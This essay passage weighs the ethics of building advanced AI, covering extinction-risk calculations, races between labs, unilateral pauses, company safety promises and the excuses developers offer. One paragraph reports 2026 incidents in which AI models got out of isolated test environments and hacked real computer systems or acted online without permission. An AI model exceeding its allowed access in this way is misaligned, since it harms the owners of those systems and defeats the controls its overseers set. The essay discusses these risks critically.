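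Contractualism mostly supports the equivalence view. Torres cites the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that nobody could reasonably reject a principle allowing extinction that does no involuntary harm to people alive now. People who never exist have no complaints. A contractualist can still say that AI developers wrong everyone whose life they risk, but not that they wrong the billions of people who might have lived later.

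A further-loss view changes the calculation a great deal. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the one-off risk of launching advanced AI against the background risk that something else destroys humanity while we wait. His rule, as Bostrom summarises it, is to wait until the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk. Ordinary deaths don't count in this calculation, because humanity survives them. Suppose, for illustration, that the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year and that, as before, safety research cuts the AI risk by a tenth each year.

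| Initial risk | Only existing people count, no discounting | Only existing people count, 3% discounting | Humanity's survival is all that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 16 years |
| 20% | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 29 years |
| 50% | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 11.3 years | Wait 38 years |
| 95% | Wait 15.5 years | Wait 17.4 years | Wait 44 years |

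The middle columns come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The last column applies Binder's rule, and there developers launch only when the risk has fallen to about 0.9%. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity if the background danger were higher or safety research slower. He also worries that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even greater risks. That fits the table, because somebody with only a few decades left loses more by waiting than humanity does.

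At a 5% risk, whether it is wrong to launch now depends almost entirely on whether future people count. At 50%, it is wrong on every set of assumptions in the table, including Bostrom's, because a decade of safety research would remove almost two-thirds of the danger. Häggström puts the risk well into double digits, so he and Bostrom could agree about a particular launch even though they disagree about much else. These results change if waiting would not make AI any safer. In that case, with 3% discounting and only existing people counted, the best choice is to launch at once at a 20% risk and never to launch at 50%.

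Torres also points out that the word "extinction" can mislead. Bostrom has defined humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, and the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include non-biological descendants with at least our moral status. On definitions like these, an AI system that killed everyone and took our place might count as humanity's continuation. Two people could therefore agree that we must avoid human extinction even if one of them is willing to see *Homo sapiens* replaced.

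People also give reasons other than extinction for thinking it wrong to build advanced AI. Häggström expects the technology to upset every part of the labour market and transform society even if it works as intended, and he thinks it unjust to do that without democratic consent. Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong fear that whoever controls obedient AI systems could dominate everyone else permanently. One argues that this could leave large numbers of people in inescapable servitude, which would be worse than death, and that Bostrom's models don't include this outcome. Others see the pursuit of immortality as hubris, or don't want that future. The AI systems may also have moral status. If they can suffer, a company that creates and copies them by the million could be wronging them, even if every human benefits.

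## Is it still wrong if someone else would build it anyway?

If the taxi driver waits, nobody else will drive his passengers at the gap. AI companies say their position is different. Several of them, in China as well as the United States, are trying to build advanced AI, so a company that stopped might leave everyone in as much danger as before. It might increase the danger by leaving the work to less careful rivals.

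Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the people who build AI can change the odds of disaster, so building it isn't like rolling dice. Other companies can copy the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Its reputation for caution also attracts staff, which gives its competitors a reason to become more cautious. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and believes it can make the total risk from AI lower than it would be without Anthropic.

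Amodei justifies building AI by claiming that people are safer because his company, Anthropic, does it. If his evidence supports that claim and Anthropic has no better option, he doesn't need an excuse. An executive who says that his investors would have sacked him for stopping offers only an excuse.

### Adding up the risk

Suppose the risk of an existential catastrophe is 20% if a careful company doesn't build advanced AI. If it does build, its safety work, including whatever others copy from it, would lower the risk by three percentage points, but its products would also make rivals hurry, which would add one point back. The risk would then be 18%. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, that two-point reduction prevents 160 million expected deaths, which is a very good reason to build.

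Suppose instead that the safety work removes only one percentage point and the company's effect on the race adds three. The total risk becomes 22%, and the company adds 160 million expected deaths, even though its intentions are just as good.

A difference in timing alone could change whether the company raises or lowers the overall risk. Suppose, as in Bostrom's example, that safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. The company's own safety work still removes three points, and the company adds to the risk only by making advanced AI arrive sooner, which leaves researchers less time to work on safety.

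| How much sooner advanced AI arrives | Points added by the lost time | Total risk with the company |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.1 | 18.1% |
| 16 months | 3.0 | 20.0% |
| 2 years | 4.7 | 21.7% |

On these figures, the company can speed up the field by about 16 months before it does more harm than good. Nobody knows whether Anthropic has done so by one month or by two years, or how many percentage points its safety work has removed, because nobody can observe the world in which its founders did something else. The baseline of 20% is also a guess, but it matters less because the company mainly needs to know which of its two effects is larger.

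There is some evidence that the safety effect isn't zero. Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework that ties its precautions to how dangerous its models become, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices won them over, and that the companies then become much more interested in those practices. But a company can adopt a framework without becoming much safer. Amodei also admits that the Race to the Top works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead accelerates the field.

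Even if the sum is correct, Amodei may be making the wrong comparison. He compares the world with Anthropic to a world without it, but Anthropic already exists and has to choose what to do now. It could stop training more powerful models and keep its safety researchers. If they could still remove two of the three points, the total would be 20 − 2 = 18%, the same as if Anthropic kept building. If they could remove more than two, building would be wrong even though it makes people safer than if the company had never existed.

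Nicholas Decker, of the blog Homo Economicus, doubts that a company could do as much after stopping. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), he argues that precautions take money and time, which only companies with a lead and some market power have to spare. If the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up and take bigger risks. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.) This explains why a lead is useful, but not why a company would use it for safety. Anthropic has apparently done so at least once. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post highly critical of the company, Amodei wrote in October that it had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

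But any developer can describe itself as the careful one. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes this point in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He compares the openly domineering talk of some American technologists with a plan that the blogger Scott Alexander defends, in which the good companies get ahead and use their lead to improve safety. Buterin thinks the two differ in tone but both amount in practice to saying that AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should go faster. Amodei denies that his Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But if five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four are mistaken, and all five have a financial interest in believing it. Their confidence is weak evidence that the total is 18% rather than 22%.

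### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

"It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", a 1975 paper by the British philosopher Jonathan Glover, is about people who defend harmful work by saying that their own part changes nothing. Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred villagers' bowls. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit tells himself that he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that we should count a tiny contribution as a fraction of the total harm, not as zero. Likewise, a company that brings advanced AI forward by a week can't count that week as zero, because fifty such companies bring it forward by almost a year.

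Glover treats the arms dealer who says "if I don't sell them, somebody else will" as a harder case than the bandits, because each bandit adds something to the harm and the dealer claims to add nothing. If the dealer's claim is true, refusing to sell can do good only through side effects, such as the example it sets. Some people would refuse anyway, like Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Glover puts much more weight on consequences and doesn't accept this as an absolute rule. For a leading AI company, the side effects of refusing could be large. If it gave up billions of dollars because it thought its product might kill everyone, politicians and its rivals' staff would find the danger harder to ignore.

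Parfit gives a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on side effects. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so neither person makes him worse off than he would otherwise have been, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself. Two equally reckless companies that each say the other would have built the dangerous system are in the same position as the gunmen.

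It is less clear that this applies to a careful company. The gunmen make no difference, but the company supposedly lowers the risk from 20% to 18%. Suppose the risk would be 10% if all its rivals stopped and it went on alone. The company would then have to stop too to remove the remaining risk. So Parfit's view gives it a strong reason to stop together with its rivals, but doesn't show that it must stop while they carry on, since that would raise the risk back to 20%.

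Some critics prefer a flat rule that you may not build a doomsday machine even if other people are already building one, just as you may not kill a man even if other people are already on their way to kill him. Defenders of the careful company answer that it has no wish to kill anyone and is more like a surgeon, who may risk killing a patient to improve her chances. The objection from consent applies here too, because the public can be asked for permission, unlike an unconscious patient who needs emergency surgery.

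Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, describes a third possibility in his 1973 article on "dirty hands". A decent politician learns that a captured rebel leader probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings. He orders the prisoner tortured because he thinks he must to save the people inside, though he believes torture is always abominable. Walzer thinks the politician is guilty even though he may have done what he ought to do. We would think less of him if he felt no guilt.

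We can say without contradiction that the politician did what he ought to do, all things considered, and wronged the prisoner in doing it, as long as "wronged" doesn't mean that he ought not to have done it. He now owes the prisoner something. Similarly, a company that lowers the total risk to 18% still exposes people to danger from its own models without their agreement. Nobody can compensate the dead, so the company would have to meet most of its obligations beforehand, for instance by being honest about the risk, accepting outside control and stopping as soon as its rivals no longer give it a reason to continue.

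### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Each company may prefer that they all slow down, yet race anyway. The usual model for this is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each rank the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the first company's ranking given first.

| | The second company pauses | The second company races |
|---|---|---|
| **The first company pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
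| **The first company races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the second company pauses, the first does better by racing (4 instead of 3), because it captures the market. If the second races, the first still does better by racing (2 instead of 1). The second company reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although both could have had 3. A promise to pause doesn't help much by itself, because each company would gain by breaking it, so they need a law or some other penalty.

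This can explain why companies race, but the rankings include profits, and the loss of a market doesn't justify endangering everybody. A company that cares only about preventing catastrophe would rank the outcomes by risk instead. Suppose it believes the risk is 5% if both pause, 10% if it races alone, 20% if its rival races alone, and 18% if both race. It should race if it knows its rival will, because 18% is lower than 20%. But if it knows its rival will pause, it should pause too, because 5% is lower than 10%. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Neither company would gain by cheating, so each needs only a good enough reason to trust the other.

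Pausing may not require much trust in the rival. If p is the probability that the rival pauses, the expected risk is 5p + 20(1 − p) for a company that pauses and 10p + 18(1 − p) for one that races. Pausing is safer whenever p is above 2/7, or about 29%. This threshold is harder to reach with more rivals. If a single holdout is enough to create the full danger, every rival has to pause. With five rivals, each with an independent 70% chance of pausing, the chance that all five pause is only about 17%.

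Some people argue that a company should follow the policy it wants every company to follow. If the people running the companies think similarly, each can expect the others to reach the same conclusion, so each should choose as if choosing for all of them. Since every company would rather they all paused than all raced, each should pause.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, replies that some companies in the race, and some that might join it, appear willing to keep going whatever anyone else does. They don't reason the way a careful company does, so a careful company can't take its own choice to pause as evidence that they will pause too. He doesn't think the benefits of superintelligence justify the present risk, and he believes only the prospect of someone else building it could justify trying.

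Carlsmith's reply works against the policy "pause, whatever the others do", but not against "pause if everyone who could soon catch up will pause", which a company could also want everyone to follow. How long the leaders can pause also depends on how far behind the holdouts are. A reckless company that needs two years to catch up is a reason not to pause for ten years, but the leaders could still pause for most of those two years and use the time for safety research.

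States make the same argument about each other, and they often compare advanced AI with nuclear weapons, which few people want a democracy to give up alone. But one country's missiles can deter another from firing, whereas building a second superintelligence doesn't make people less likely to lose control of the first. The comparison is stronger if, as Amodei believes, carefully built AI is one of the best defences against carelessly built AI. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The better those restrictions work, the more time the United States has to slow down.

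### Stopping alone and stopping together

In the autumn of 2026, Scott Alexander gave the name SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", to the view that companies must stop whether or not they expect others to continue. He applies the term to countries and employees too. Alexander opposes SURA. According to *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, Alexander would most like a global pause but expects the attempt to fail. In that case, he wants the companies that take safety seriously to be in a position to reach superintelligence first. Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

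Häggström goes further in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He thinks it obvious that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay or prevent it. That seems right if stopping would delay the catastrophe. Alexander and Decker deny that it would, or think the delay would reduce later safety too much, so the principle doesn't settle their disagreement with him.

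In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes a middle course between stopping for good and racing until everyone signs a treaty. One leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, on a definition that suits the way it works, and moves the staff to alignment research and products. If the others don't follow, it resumes, having lost some of its lead but learned whether its rivals meant what they said. Irving also doubts that promising to stop if others do would be easier for companies. To keep that promise, they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing and why, which he says companies seldom do.

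On the example's original figures, a duty to stop unilaterally is hard to defend, because stopping raises the risk from 18% to 20% unless announcing it changes what others do. If the company actually raises the total risk to 22%, it should stop regardless of what its rivals do. In both cases, it should stop if the others will. That conditional duty achieves little if a company can satisfy it by waiting. Tech Trenches recalls that in June 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down only if every rival did the same, and calls this a pledge that it would never have to keep, because one of them would always refuse. So a company that makes stopping conditional on its rivals must also work to get them to stop, by stating its terms, letting outsiders check its compliance and supporting laws that bind its rivals.

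### What the companies have promised

Anthropic made a stronger promise in 2023, when the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying this could require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". The promise included no exception for what competitors were doing.

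Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive's reason was that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* quotes the policy's warning that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe". When announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that new measures would make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

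This is the argument that 18% is better than 20%, and it could be correct. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, so competition can't fully explain why a promise that made sense then had stopped making sense. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change within Anthropic, partly accepts this. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that Karnofsky thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and aspirational goals are better. Mowshowitz himself treats the change as a matter of trust. The loss of trust is easy to underrate. Companies can escape an assurance game only if they believe one another, and Anthropic had just shown that it would withdraw a promise when competition made it hard to keep.

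Over the following months the discussion moved towards slowing down together. *Pacing the Frontier* was the title of an open letter in July 2026, and Amodei took up the phrase in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that its employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
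- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The first step is the only one Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. It is a sensible place to start, since evaluators could supply the evidence that Irving thinks companies lack.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei's proposal. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had already discussed a voluntary pause with OpenAI's staff. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, identifies governments as the obstacle. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back.

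On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic had also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic is taking both steps without waiting for others to agree, though Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders can't check the original training date or the new one.

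Häggström finds the 14 days absurdly short. He calculates that even if six more generations of models remain before people lose control, the waits add up to only 84 days. If they delayed the whole field, and safety research cut a 20% risk by a tenth each year, 84 days would lower the risk by about half a percentage point. That would prevent nearly 40 million expected deaths, so the delay would be well worth it, but almost all of the danger would remain. If the rest of the field doesn't wait, the benefit is smaller.

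OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the leading companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and raise them only as safeguards improve. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI had suspended training of its most capable models in September, which put it at a competitive disadvantage, and now argues that a company that slows down alone can't know whether others are doing the same. The proposal doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. Without those terms, it may not be enough even for companies that want to cooperate, and it wouldn't restrain one that would race regardless.

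Amodei still calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, but a pause that also bound those states would address that concern. His other reasons are that AI will bring great benefits and that he thinks people can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included everyone. If Amodei would refuse even that pause, he can't rest his case on what his rivals would do and has to argue that the benefits alone justify imposing the risk on people who haven't agreed to it.

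## If building it is wrong, are the developers excused?

Suppose every defence of building advanced AI fails, including Amodei's, and building it is wrong at present. Some of its developers may still have an excuse. They may not know how dangerous it is, or they may know the risk and sincerely believe that taking it is right. They may be under so much pressure to continue that they can't stop, or they may play too small a part to deserve much blame.

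If building advanced AI is wrong in the evidence-relative sense, developers can't plead that the danger was impossible to foresee. They have to argue instead that they failed to see what the evidence showed, and that this failure wasn't their fault.

### What the developers knew

Many of the people in charge can't say that. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year Amodei told an interviewer that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation might be between 10% and 25%. (His figure included people misusing AI, and not every such catastrophe would kill everyone.)

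In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also said the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that the estimate was his own, not Anthropic's, and that he thinks current models pose little risk. A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going responsibly at full speed for much longer.

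Developers who think their work carries a 10% risk of catastrophe aren't excused just because they don't know that one will happen. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, compares two people who spoon cyanide into someone's coffee. Anne believes that it is sugar, and her mistake isn't her fault, so she seems blameless. Alice thinks that it is equally likely to be sugar or cyanide, and spoons it in anyway. She doesn't know that she is poisoning anyone, but she is plainly to blame. Few of us would excuse her even if she had thought the chance of cyanide was only 10%.

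The incidents of 2026 also make it hard for developers to claim they didn't know that AI agents might exceed the limits set for them. In July an OpenAI model being tested in an isolated environment hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and within weeks Anthropic and Meta admitted that their own systems had carried out hacks. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* describes three cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments run by outside companies and got into real computer systems without permission. The UK's AI Security Institute separately reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic later overhauled part of its training infrastructure after finding it hard to keep its checks in step with the number of new environments.

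These incidents are poor evidence that AI will kill everyone, because Anthropic had deliberately run the models in its three cases without their normal cybersecurity safeguards, and badly configured environments helped them get out. But the incidents do affect who can claim to have been surprised. In 2023 an engineer who left a gap in a test environment could say she had never heard of a model getting out through one, but by the autumn of 2026 she no longer could. Saying that the model acted on its own wouldn't help her much either. As an article on AIhub argues, people who explain a failure by a system's "autonomous nature" draw attention away from human decisions about how to train it, what to permit it to do and where to deploy it.

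Other developers sincerely think the danger is negligible. Tricia Griffin, who interviewed more than 40 AI developers for her doctoral thesis, says in Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects* that we should "go easy on the hype", and that chief executives have a financial incentive to talk as if human-level AI were near. An engineer who agrees with her doesn't think he is risking anyone's life. He is in Anne's position, as long as he isn't to blame for believing this.

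*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) describes a man who drinks several beers, drives off thinking an accident is unlikely, and runs over a pedestrian. It also describes a doctor who honestly believes a drug is safe for his patient, but only because he was too lazy to read the warning about heart conditions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say we shouldn't judge such people by the probabilities they had in mind. For the doctor, we should use the probability he would have assigned if he had read the literature.

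An engineer who has never opened his own company's risk reports is like the lazy doctor. One who has read them, followed the arguments and remains unconvinced has the best factual excuse of anyone in the industry, even if he has misjudged the evidence. That excuse isn't available to the 1,386 employees of leading AI companies who, by the count in Financial Express (2026), have signed the July letter on pacing the frontier. Because they asked for ways to slow AI development so that people could deal with its risks, they can hardly say they thought those risks negligible.

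Many people are probably in between, in that they would give a worrying estimate of the risk if asked but never think about it at work. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of training research there and at OpenAI, drew roughly this contrast between the two companies. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic understand them well and race anyway.

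It isn't obvious whether developers who worry about the risk are more to blame than those who never think about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) reports that some philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman, think a person must have the relevant belief consciously in mind when she acts. On that view, an engineer at OpenAI who is too preoccupied to think about the risk may have an excuse that a worried engineer at Anthropic lacks. Others reply that we could then avoid blame by not thinking about what we were doing. They give the example of a babysitter who seems to be to blame when she forgets a child's allergy and feeds her the wrong food. The second view is more plausible here. On Strawson's account, we blame people for disregarding others, and a developer who never thinks about a one-in-ten chance of killing people clearly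 disregards them.

### Believing that the gamble is right

A developer can also get the facts right and the morality wrong. Suppose an executive accepts that the risk of extinction is 10% and believes, after careful thought, that the prospect of curing most diseases makes it worth taking. We are assuming that he is mistaken. The philosopher Gideon Rosen has an argument, similar to one of Zimmerman's, that would probably clear him of blame. It treats moral ignorance like Anne's ignorance about the cyanide:

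1. If someone does wrong out of ignorance, she is to blame for it only if she is to blame for being ignorant.
2. Nobody can decide at will what to believe. So if she is to blame for her ignorance, it must be because of something she did or failed to do earlier, such as not asking a question or not reading a warning.
3. The same test applies to that earlier failure. She is to blame for it only if she knew at the time that she was doing wrong, or if she is to blame for not knowing.
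4. We can repeat this step as often as necessary, but blame can enter only at a point where she did something while believing that she shouldn't. If there was no such point, she is blameless for everything that followed.

Rosen applies this to an ancient slaveholder who knows that slavery is awful for slaves. But nobody around him has ever suggested that keeping them is wrong, and he thinks about morality as much as an ordinary person does. Rosen concludes that he is blameless.

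The executive differs from the slaveholder because critics have offered him arguments for years. If he refused to listen, he may have broken a duty to look into the matter. But suppose he turned down a meeting with critics because he was busy and thought he had heard it all before. On Rosen's argument, he is to blame for that only if he knew he ought to go, or if his ignorance resulted from an earlier act that he knew was wrong. Most executives would probably be excused by that test.

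Most other people could be excused in the same way, which is a reason to distrust the argument. Rosen concludes that we never know that anybody is blameworthy, because we can never be sure that they knowingly did wrong. He also counts someone as ignorant if she knows that her act is wrong but doesn't realise that morality outweighs her other reasons. An executive who said "I know this is wrong, but winning matters more" might therefore have an excuse.

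Harman first replies, building on work by Alexander Guerrero, that the argument fails to distinguish ignorance from false belief. Anne is excused because she falsely believed something that would have made her act harmless if true. Alice had no such belief and has no excuse, as Rosen later granted. The same holds for moral questions. A developer who goes ahead while unsure whether the gamble is permissible is like Alice. We don't need to find an earlier wrong to blame her for, because she is now doing something she thinks may well be wrong.

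Some AI researchers might claim an exception. Harman allows that someone may be blameless if she isn't sure that any of her options is permissible. A researcher might fear that building advanced AI is wrong but that leaving it to careless people is wrong too. But hardly anyone doubts that resigning and taking an ordinary job is permissible, so this exception covers only those who seriously believe they have a duty to stay.

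Harman also shows that the argument doesn't excuse people who merely forget. Suppose a doctor forgets to check a chart and prescribes an antibiotic to a patient who is allergic to it. She believes that she should check in cases like this, so her mistake doesn't come from a false belief that she needn't. An engineer who forgets to check that a test environment is sealed may be in the same position. Harman claims only that Rosen has given no reason to think such people blameless, not that they are always to blame.

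William FitzPatrick objects to a later step in the regress. His example is Mr Potter, the businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who closes a business and puts many people out of work. Potter has thought about it and sincerely believes he is being "permissively aggressive", when he is really being ruthless. FitzPatrick argues that a careful thinker couldn't easily make this mistake, so Potter must have managed his beliefs badly, perhaps without ever noticing. FitzPatrick thinks we can still blame him if he had the ability and the opportunity to learn better but failed because he was, for example, arrogant or dismissive of other people.

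Harman goes further and thinks that many people are to blame for acting wrongly even though they believed they were doing nothing wrong and had managed their moral beliefs well. They are to blame if they were aware of the features that made the act wrong. An executive who knows that his work could kill billions of people who never agreed to it knows what is wrong with it, even if he wouldn't call it wrong, so on this view the sincere gambler has no excuse.

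### Shares and disagreement among experts

Harman's view seems too strict for questions on which careful people disagree. In *Ethics is Hard! What Follows?* (2019), she herself stresses that smart, thoughtful people who are trying to live morally still go wrong. Bostrom and Häggström have both studied the risks of AI for many years, yet they disagree about whether a large risk of extinction could be worth taking. Someone who sides with Bostrom after considering both views fairly isn't much like Mr Potter. That person is harder to excuse for overlooking the question of consent, which can be understood without a formula.

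Developers with a financial stake in AI are less likely to give the case against building it a fair hearing. Michelle Moody-Adams argues that people who profit from a practice often unknowingly avoid learning what is wrong with it. AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both been preparing to sell shares to the public.

Suppose 95% of large shareholders would come to believe that building advanced AI is right if it were right, and 85% would come to believe it even if it were wrong. A shareholder who began 50% confident that building is right, and then treated her conviction as evidence, should become only 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85) = 53% confident. She can examine the arguments too, but the money may affect how she weighs them. So a shareholder who understands her position should often be unsure whether building is right, and that uncertainty doesn't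 excuse her if she builds it.

### Pressure from rivals, employers and states

Coxon says that people at Anthropic are locked in a race because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. If that means people are safer when Anthropic builds advanced AI, it is a justification, and we are assuming it fails. The remaining possible excuse is pressure, since a company that stops may lose its market and an engineer who refuses may lose her job.

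Pressure can excuse people. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Bob could have saved Tom's life only by giving up his own. Bob does nothing and Tom dies, but we don't usually blame Bob, because saving Tom would have required too great a sacrifice. The law of duress is stricter. The Model Penal Code, an influential American model for criminal law, excuses someone who gives in to a threat of violence that a person of reasonable firmness couldn't have resisted. It doesn't excuse someone who gives in to save his income, or who recklessly put himself where such threats were likely. English law doesn't accept duress as a defence to murder.

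Moral blame needn't follow the law, but the same considerations matter. Losing a market is a small harm compared with a serious risk to everyone alive, and we wouldn't excuse a carmaker for selling cars with bad brakes just because its rivals did. The founders of AI companies also chose to enter the race. A salary is a weak excuse too, because a capable engineer can usually find other well-paid work, but someone who would lose her visa and has children to support has a better case for staying a few more months.

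Some philosophers think we can blame people only if they believed they had a permissible alternative. But "I had no choice" usually means the alternatives required a sacrifice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that even someone with a gun to his head has a choice if we count sacrificing his life as an option. A developer who can resign has a much easier option.

Some forms of refusal require more sacrifice than others. Maastricht University quotes Griffin as saying that developers can quit, do a bad job on purpose, or become whistleblowers, and that whistleblowing often means giving up any future career. So pressure may excuse an engineer for keeping quiet in public without excusing her for continuing the work.

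States can apply much stronger pressure. Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme, worked on aircraft design as a prisoner under Stalin. An AI researcher in his position would have an excellent excuse, but a chief executive who fears losing a government contract would not, because the company would only lose a customer.

### Many hands

So many officials contribute to a government decision that it can be hard to say who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the "problem of many hands" in 1980. AI development has the same problem, since hundreds of people may each write part of one system.

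Griffin, Green and Welie (2025), in *Excuses, excuses*, argue that AI developers are central to the business and science of AI but that others don't treat them as moral agents, and that this is unjustifiable. (Baron's paper on excuses has the same title.) Devdiscourse's *‘Problem of many hands’ shields AI developers from blame* (2025) summarises four excuses that they find developers using, and their replies:

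- **Intention.** Developers say that they answer only for the uses they intended. But if they can foresee misuse, they should at least design against it.
- **Ignorance.** Developers say that they can't predict how people will use a system. But they choose and prepare the data, so they are well placed to anticipate problems.
- **Compulsion.** Developers say that they follow orders. But they often have discretion over a model's parameters and thresholds.
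- **Inevitability.** Developers say that some harm always comes with progress. But if they expect harm, they have all the more reason to reduce it.

The replies work better for ordinary harms, such as a biased algorithm, than for extinction. A developer who loses control of a system can't blame its users in the first place, and adjusting a threshold may do little to reduce the risk of extinction.

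The evidence comes from 12 existing studies of developers. Some developers showed strong convictions, while others admitted they had never seriously considered how their code affected society. Many wanted to discuss ethics but trusted few colleagues enough to do so. Some had deliberately written poor code when told to build something unethical, and others had given up raising concerns because managers ignored them. These findings support a partial excuse for developers who tried to object without success. They are less informative about staff at the leading AI companies, where people openly discuss the risk of extinction.

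Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner offer a way to put numbers on a person's part. They compare what she did with each alternative she had, and define her degree of blameworthiness for an outcome, relative to that alternative, as

δ × (N − c) / N

where δ is how much less likely the alternative would have made the outcome, c is the extra cost of the alternative to her, and N is a number larger than any of the costs. A larger N means that costs excuse less. If the alternative would have been no safer, δ is zero, and if it would have cost her nothing extra, c is zero. Her overall degree is the highest figure she gets for any alternative.

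Suppose the risk of extinction is 20%. One engineer's refusal would lower it by 0.1 percentage points, while the whole industry could lower it by 18 points by stopping. The costs below are invented, with N set at 100.

| Who could have acted differently | δ | c | Degree of blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer, by resigning | 0.001 | 10 | 0.0009 |
| The same engineer, by publishing hidden test results | 0.003 | 60 | 0.0012 |
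| The whole industry, by stopping | 0.18 | 10 | 0.162 |

If those are the engineer's only alternatives, her degree is 0.0012. Publishing would be much worse for her than resigning, but it would do enough extra good to count for more.

The engineer's figure looks negligible because the formula measures changes in probability and ignores how bad the outcome is. A man who breaks his neighbour's dish for fun gets a degree of 1. But lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points would prevent eight million expected deaths, so it doesn't follow from her lower figure that she is less to blame than he is.

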